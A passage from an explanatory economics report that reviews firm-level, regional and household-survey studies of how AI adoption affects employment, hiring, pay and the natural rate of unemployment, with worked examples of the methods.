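| Bonin and colleagues | Danish firms that first reported AI use in 2023 | Firms reporting no use, each measured against its own path | Late 2025 | −11% |
| Chandar and Klein Teeselink | Companies whose job advertisements involve generative AI | Similar foreign affiliates of other companies | March 2026 | Senior +6.7%, junior −3% |
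| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish workplaces that encourage chatbots | Workplaces with the same occupations that do not | December 2024 | No change; effects over 2% ruled out |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Any firm whose executives say it uses AI | None; executives judge the effect | January 2026 | Over 90% report no effect |

The two Danish studies are the hardest to reconcile because they use similar registers from the same country. Timing explains part of the difference. Humlum and Vestergaard's data end when the gap in the central bank's study was about 6 per cent, not 11. The workplaces they studied may also have begun to encourage chatbots well after 2023, leaving less time for an effect to appear. But 6 per cent is three times the largest effect they consider plausible.

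Everyone in the worker survey had a job in one of the 11 occupations in mid-2024, so the results on individual pay and hours cannot include people whom firms never hired. Those results could hold even if firms recruited fewer people. Only the results for whole workplaces conflict with the central bank's study.

The comparison group may explain much of that conflict. Many workers use chatbots without encouragement, so encouragement raises the share of users only from roughly 41 to 76 per cent. If employment responds in proportion to use, a difference of at most 2 per cent between workplaces that encourage use and those that do not would be consistent with an effect of almost 6 per cent from moving between no use and universal use. The central bank's study has a similar weakness, because staff at firms that report no AI use may use chatbots on their phones. The comparison group therefore helps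 explain the conflict only if use differed more between the central bank's two groups of firms than between workplaces with and without encouragement.

Firm size helps to explain why the multinationals look different from the average Danish adopter. Companies with foreign affiliates are usually large, and large Danish adopters also changed their mix of workers without cutting total employment. But large Danish adopters moved away from exposed occupations, whereas senior workers at the foreign affiliates moved towards them. Growth at adopters fits Hampole and colleagues' finding that listed companies using earlier kinds of AI grew faster.

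It is not clear why small firms hire less. Ramp reports that small businesses are less likely to use AI but use it more intensively when they do, perhaps because they have no separate finance or engineering team. A small firm might use AI instead of hiring its first finance or engineering employee. But executives at large firms expect the largest job cuts over the next three years, so the Danish pattern may not last.

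Payroll records also leave out freelancers, so studies that rely on them miss any replacement of freelancers with AI. Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, studied Ramp customers that had hired people through sites such as Upwork and Fiverr before ChatGPT appeared. More than half of those that spent money on such sites in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing on them three years later. Among the firms that had relied on freelancers most, each dollar drop in freelance spending came with only three cents more spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. The other 97 cents may not all be savings from AI, because some firms may have given the work to employees or stopped doing it.

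Comparing adopters with non-adopters is also becoming harder as more firms use AI. The share of surveyed Danish firms using AI rose from 15 per cent in 2023 to 43 per cent in 2025, and Danmarks Nationalbank's *AI og arbejdsmarkedet* (2026) puts it at 59 per cent. Bonin and colleagues consider firms that did not use AI in 2025 too unusual to serve as a comparison group for new adopters. Future studies will probably have to compare firms by how much they use AI, for which tasks and since when, but few official surveys have recorded this from the start.

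## Effects on industries, regions and the whole economy

French manufacturers that bought robots between 2010 and 2015 took on more workers while their competitors cut jobs. In *Competing with Robots*, Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020) counted only 598 buyers among 55,390 firms, but they employed a fifth of manufacturing workers. Comparing adopters with other firms would have suggested that robots created jobs, even though industries whose firms adopted more robots tended to lose jobs overall.

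### From one firm to the market

AI can also affect workers at firms that don't compete with the adopter. Suppose AI lets insurers lower premiums by 2.5 per cent and cut 400 of their 10,000 jobs. Their business customers employ a million people, and insurance makes up 2 per cent of these customers' costs, so those costs fall by 0.05 per cent. If the customers pass this saving on, sell 0.05 per cent more and hire in proportion, they add 500 jobs, more than the insurers cut. The 4 per cent loss at insurers would be easy to see in employment records, but the 0.05 per cent gain spread over a million workers would be far too small to detect.

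When a town gains or loses jobs, changes in local spending usually make the effect larger. If 400 people in one town lose their jobs, its cafés and hairdressers lose customers too. Higher profits from AI also lead to spending, but the shareholders who receive them may live and spend elsewhere.

Workers also change occupations and move to other places. An analyst who loses her job and becomes an office manager is still employed, but she may have taken a job that someone else would have got.

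### Building a region's exposure

Regional data capture some of these effects because they count everyone who works in an area, including people at start-ups, rival firms and cafés. US studies often use commuting zones, which are groups of counties whose residents mostly work within the same group. The mainland US has 722 of them.

Few surveys record AI use by commuting zone, so researchers estimate it from the industries in each zone:

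Exposure = Σ (industry's earlier share of local jobs × national change in the industry's AI use)

Economists call this a shift-share measure. The "shift" is the national change and the "share" is the local one. Some researchers use occupations in place of industries. Here is an example with two towns of equal size:

| | Share of jobs in Ruth's town | Share of jobs in the other town | National rise in AI use |
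|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | 40% | 10% | 20 points |
| Everything else | 60% | 90% | 5 points |
| Exposure | 11 | 6.5 | |

For Ruth's town, the sum is 0.4 × 20 plus 0.6 × 5. Suppose the share of adults in work then falls by 0.9 percentage points more in Ruth's town than in the other. Exposure differs by 4.5, so each extra point of exposure goes with a fall of 0.2 points in the employment rate. With hundreds of regions, researchers estimate the same number from a regression:

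Change in employment rate = a + b × exposure + controls

The method assumes that without AI, employment in the two towns would have changed equally, apart from the differences the controls capture. This is a strong assumption, because a town's industries also determine how much cheap imports or high interest rates hurt it. The method also assumes that insurers in both towns adopt AI at about the national rate.

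A local boom can also lead firms to buy AI and hire people at the same time, which would hide any job losses from AI. Researchers therefore often use an instrument based on a much older mix of industries and on AI use outside the region.

### The national effect can have the opposite sign

In the regression, *b* measures the difference between more and less exposed regions. Anything AI does to all regions equally, such as raising national income, goes into *a*, along with every other national change. The table keeps *b* at −0.2 and varies the gain the two towns share.

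| Shared gain from AI | Ruth's town | Other town | Gap | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.2 | −1.3 | −0.9 | −1.75 |
| +1.75 | −0.45 | +0.45 | −0.9 | 0 |
| +3 | +0.8 | +1.7 | −0.9 | +1.25 |

A researcher would report the same gap in all three cases, though AI lowers employment in the first and raises it in the third. The gap does not include the shared gain, which has to be estimated with a model or other evidence. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) faced this problem in *Robots and Jobs*, a study of US commuting zones from 1990 to 2007. One more robot per thousand workers lowered a zone's employment rate by 0.39 percentage points relative to other zones. When they used a model to allow for trade between zones, they estimated a national fall of 0.2 percentage points.

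Migration can distort even the relative effect. Suppose each town has 100,000 adults, of whom 70,000 work, and AI eliminates 2,000 jobs in Ruth's town. The employment rate there falls to 68 per cent, 2 points below the other town's. If the 2,000 people then move to the other town and find jobs that would not otherwise have existed, the rate becomes 69.4 per cent in Ruth's town and 70.6 per cent in the other, and the gap shrinks to 1.2 points. But the gap in the number of people employed grows from 2.9 to 5.7 per cent of the original 70,000, although the two towns together employ as many people as before.

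Trade can bias the comparison in either direction. If Ruth's company takes customers from insurers in the other town, employment there falls and her town looks better. If builders in the other town expand because insurance is cheaper, her town looks worse.

### Commuting zones before generative AI

Two studies of the 722 commuting zones found that regions with more AI fared worse than others before ChatGPT appeared. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues (2024) studied the decades 2000–2010 and 2010–2020. They measured adoption by the growth of occupations in which employers most often ask for machine-learning and data-analysis software in job advertisements. Their instrument combined this growth in 188 industries nationwide with each zone's mix of industries in 1980.

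A one-standard-deviation increase in AI adoption lowered the share of the population in work by 1 percentage point over a decade. Employment fell most among low-skilled and production workers, but rose among the top tenth of earners and in science and engineering jobs. Unlike robot adoption, AI adoption was concentrated in services, but employment fell in both services and manufacturing.

Without the instrument, the estimated effect was about 15 per cent as large. Bonfiglioli and colleagues attribute the difference to local booms that raised both adoption and hiring. That is plausible, but most of the estimated loss then depends on the instrument. The estimate stayed negative in their tests for other local and industry shocks, though it ranged from about 30 per cent smaller to almost 90 per cent larger than the main result.

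Their measure may also capture more than AI. Huang (2025), in *The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that they count essentially all computer and mathematical occupations except actuaries as AI occupations. Growth in these jobs could reflect ordinary software as much as machine learning.

Huang used a 2021 government survey that asked firms about five technologies, including machine learning and voice recognition. She assumed that no firm used them in 2010, and combined each industry's adoption rate with each zone's 2010 industry mix. For her instrument, she used AI adoption in European industries and each zone's industry mix in 1990, before most firms had invested heavily in information technology. European adoption should reflect worldwide progress in AI rather than a boom in a particular US industry.

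Between 2010 and 2021, one standard deviation more exposure to AI lowered the employment rate by 0.98 percentage points and average annual pay by 2.3 per cent, though the pay estimate is less precise. Workers with a high-school education lost most, and employment fell more among men than women. People aged 16 to 25 and over 45 lost more than those aged 26 to 45.

Huang also tested whether the zones exposed to AI after 2010 had already been losing jobs between 1980 and 2010, and found no significant link. In one version of the test, however, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an earlier decline as large as the later one. The two studies' similar results are weaker confirmation than they seem, because they cover the same places in overlapping years.

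### From Huang's regions to the nation

To estimate the national effect, Huang built a model in which regions trade with each other and firms pay a fixed cost to adopt AI. She chose its parameters so that it reproduced her regional estimates exactly. The table shows the national effect if one more firm in every thousand adopted AI.

| | AI saves 27% of labour cost in the tasks it takes over | Range for savings below 30% |
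|---|---|---|
| Employment rate | +0.14 points | −0.20 to +0.15 points |
| Average pay | +1.0% | −0.8% to +1.0% |
| Output | +5.5% | +2.3% to +5.5% |

Acemoglu and Restrepo argued that employment can fall if AI reduces costs only slightly. If it reduces them more, higher incomes increase spending on work that AI can't do, including local services, and national employment rises even though the regions most exposed to AI fall behind.

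The estimated effects are hard to believe, since one more adopter per thousand firms is unlikely to raise national output by 5.5 per cent. The 27 per cent saving is an average from two experiments with generative AI, which the firms in Huang's data did not have. The model also assumes that workers never move between regions and can change jobs at no cost. It is still useful for showing that the same regional losses are consistent with either a national loss or a national gain.

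### Generative AI by state and industry

The best-known regional study of generative AI, *AI, Output, and Employment* (Johnston and Makridis, 2026), found gains. It compared industries across US states, using records that cover over 95 per cent of employers from 2017 to 2024. Johnston and Makridis calculated each state industry's exposure to generative AI from the occupations it employed before the pandemic, which vary between states even within an industry. The oil industry in Texas, for example, employs a different mix of programmers and other staff from the one in Oklahoma. They then followed each state industry's output, employment and pay.

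They found that one standard deviation more exposure to AI raised output by 7 per cent. In an article for ProMarket, Makridis and Johnston put the rise at roughly 10 per cent by 2024. Employment rose by 3.9 per cent and total pay by 4.8 per cent. Employment rose by about 4 per cent where AI needs a person to work with it. Where AI can work alone, employment did not change significantly and total pay fell slightly.

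If pay is 60 per cent of output, a rise of 4.8 per cent in pay and 10 per cent in output gives workers about 29 cents of each extra dollar of output. Makridis and Johnston also write that labour's share of output falls by five percentage points, but their figures imply a fall of about three points, from 60 to about 57 per cent. They probably meant that the share falls by 5 per cent of its starting level.

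These results show whether an industry did better in states where its jobs were more exposed to AI, not whether AI created jobs nationally. The study's fixed effects remove changes shared by all industries in a state, such as changes in local spending, and changes shared by one industry across all states. If insurers in Connecticut used AI to take customers from insurers in Ohio, the estimate would be positive even if the industry gained no jobs overall.

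A simple comparison of industries can give the opposite result. Dallas Express' *The New AI Reality* describes an analysis by J. Scott Davis of the Dallas Fed, in which employment fell in the tenth of sectors most exposed to AI after ChatGPT's release, while total US employment rose by about 2.5 per cent. Davis's comparison includes industry-wide changes, which Johnston and Makridis remove, but it also includes the effects of other things that can shrink an industry, such as higher interest rates.

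The timing of the gains is also a problem. They began in 2021, which Makridis and Johnston attribute to early business tools such as GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. But Copilot was only in limited preview that year, and such tools were probably not common enough to affect whole industries. Companies were also hiring heavily for exposed jobs during the pandemic boom. That alone could have made an industry grow faster in states where it had more programmers, and the fixed effects would not remove this difference.

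Makridis and Johnston found that the employment gains were concentrated in states where workers changed jobs often before the pandemic, and that the effect on employment was practically zero in low-turnover states. They conclude that people have to move between firms and occupations for AI to raise employment. The finding fits the theory, but high-turnover states may also have grown faster for other reasons.

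Makridis, Highfill and Samuels measured the AI use that workers reported in 2025 and early 2026, rather than exposure to AI. Industries within states that used AI more had stronger output growth after 2020. The differences in employment were also positive, but imprecise. They call these results descriptive. Most of the growth could have come before the AI use, and successful industries may be quicker to buy new tools.

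The commuting-zone studies count all local employment, including jobs at shops that lose customers, whereas Johnston and Makridis compare individual industries and remove changes shared by a whole state. Because the methods differ, the earlier regional losses and these later gains don't show that generative AI is better for jobs than older AI.

### Following people from month to month

Studying how changes within jobs relate to hiring requires data on both for the same kinds of workers. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, used the US government's monthly household survey, which covers many of the same people in consecutive months. Interviewers ask employed people whether they have changed employer since the previous month and, if not, whether their work activities have changed.

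Ahn and Carollo grouped occupations by Eloundou and colleagues' exposure score. The most exposed group, with scores of 75 per cent or higher, includes programmers, bookkeeping clerks and insurance claims clerks, and makes up 4 per cent of the labour force. The least exposed group, with scores below 25 per cent, makes up 34 per cent.

| Monthly rate | Average 2012–2026, least exposed | Average 2012–2026, most exposed | Since late 2022 |
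|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployed people who find a job | 27.7% | 24.4% | Fell most for the most exposed |
| Employed people who change employer | 2.7% | 1.9% | Fell in every group, but most for the most exposed |
| People in the same job whose activities change | 1.1% | 1.1% | Rose fastest for the most exposed from about 2025 |

From the end of 2022 to May 2026, unemployment rose by 1.4 percentage points in the most exposed group and by 0.4 points in the least exposed. The job-loss rate rose only slightly faster in the most exposed group, so most of the difference came from slower hiring. This agrees with the payroll and Danish evidence that firms hired fewer people without dismissing more.

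Ahn and Carollo also measured AI adoption in each industry by the share of job advertisements in which employers ask for AI skills. Workers with above-average exposure in industries with above-average adoption make up 24 per cent of the labour force. Their unemployment rate rose by almost 1 percentage point, and their job-finding rate fell more than that of exposed workers in low-adoption industries. Exposed workers' wages grew faster than those of other workers before large language models appeared, but that advantage roughly halved afterwards.

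Ahn and Carollo conclude that firms have reorganised tasks among their existing staff while hiring fewer people for exposed work. The rates in the table support this, and no other study covers both changes so directly. But job-finding began to fall about two years before activity changes became more common, so the two may have different causes. The survey has no question about whether AI changed the person's activities, or about which activities changed. Slow hiring could produce the same answers without AI. For example, an insurer might divide a departing analyst's work among her colleagues instead of replacing her.

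The choice of exposure score matters here too. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) used a different score and found that unemployment had risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 in the least exposed fifth. A fifth is a much broader group than Ahn and Carollo's 4 per cent, so its average could hide a large rise among programmers and clerks.

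### Has AI raised the natural rate of unemployment?

Even in a healthy economy, some people are unemployed because they are between jobs or lack the skills employers want. The natural rate of unemployment is the rate that remains after removing the effects of the business cycle. Ahn and Carollo estimate that the natural rate rose by about 0.2 percentage points between the end of 2022 and mid-2026.

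They first separated each group's monthly job-loss and job-finding rates into a long-run trend, a cycle and noise. They then calculated the group's natural rate from the two trends:

Natural rate = job-loss rate ÷ (job-loss rate + job-finding rate)

For example, if 0.7 per cent of workers lose their jobs each month and 22.9 per cent of the unemployed find one, the natural rate of unemployment is 3.0 per cent. If the job-finding rate falls to 19.9 per cent, the natural rate rises to 3.4 per cent. If this happened only in a group that makes up 24 per cent of the labour force, the national rate would rise by about 0.1 percentage points.

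Ahn and Carollo measured each group's contribution by holding its natural rate at the level of December 2022:

| Exposure of occupation | AI adoption in industry | Contribution to the rise |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | 0.12 points |
| High | Low | 0.05 points |
| Low | High | Almost none |
| Low | Low | 0.05 points |

The groups with high exposure therefore account for 0.17 points of the rise. Ahn and Carollo suggest that the contribution from workers with low exposure and adoption reflects other causes, such as immigration. The estimates are also very uncertain, as the reported ranges are wide even though they have only a 68 per cent chance of containing the true value. Ahn and Carollo describe the results as pointing to a risk that AI will raise the natural rate.

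They checked the size with a model of mismatch, in which unemployment rises when job prospects become more unequal:

Rise in structural unemployment ≈ U ÷ (α × f × √(2π)) × rise in the spread of job-finding chances due to AI

U is the initial unemployment rate, f is the initial job-finding rate, and α measures how strongly hiring responds to vacancies. If U is 4 per cent, f is 30 per cent and the spread rises by 0.8 percentage points, the result is 0.14 points when α is 0.3 and 0.09 points when α is 0.5.

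This is only partly an independent check, because it uses the same survey and the same measures of AI. Ahn and Carollo predicted each person's chance of finding a job from AI exposure, AI adoption, age, sex, education and the number of vacancies per unemployed worker in the occupation. They estimated these relationships from data for 2023 onwards, then applied them to earlier years as well. When more job advertisements mention AI, differences in adoption scores can grow, which widens the predicted differences in job prospects. This widening would be attributed to AI even if actual job prospects had not become more unequal.

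The lower job-finding rate among workers exposed to AI partly predates ChatGPT. From 2023 onward, unemployed people with high AI exposure and adoption were 7.7 percentage points less likely to find a job in a given month than comparable people with low exposure and adoption. But the raw gap between these groups averaged 5.6 points from 2012 to 2026, and most of that period came before ChatGPT.

We can attribute the 0.17 points to AI only if nothing else permanently reduced hiring in exposed jobs after 2022. The mismatch calculation uses vacancies per unemployed worker to help control for slumps in an occupation, but the trend method relies on separating lasting changes from temporary ones. Ahn and Carollo assumed a business cycle of three years and had less than four years of data after ChatGPT's release, so they could have mistaken a long slump in office hiring for a permanent change. They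 also left out March 2020 to December 2021, which keeps the pandemic from distorting the trends but makes it harder to tell how much of the later fall was a return to normal after the boom.

In another test, meant to separate the effects of AI from those of remote work, AI exposure was still associated with slower job-finding. That test looks unreliable. Remote work was associated with a 73-percentage-point higher chance of finding a job, probably because only people who already have a job can report working remotely.

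An effect of about this size would fit the payroll evidence on young workers. Atkinson, an economist at the Dallas Fed, calculated in January 2026 that if the entire fall in young people's employment in the jobs most exposed to AI had become unemployment, it would have raised the national unemployment rate by only 0.1 percentage points.

*Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026) also found that job-finding fell more in highly exposed occupations, with the largest falls among people with stable work histories. But the Richmond Fed's *Aggregate or Structural?* (2026) estimates that less exposed workers account for roughly half of the national decline since mid-2023. Something other than AI's direct effect on exposed jobs probably slowed hiring for these less exposed workers. If it also slowed hiring for exposed workers, AI's contribution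 to the natural rate is smaller than 0.17 points.
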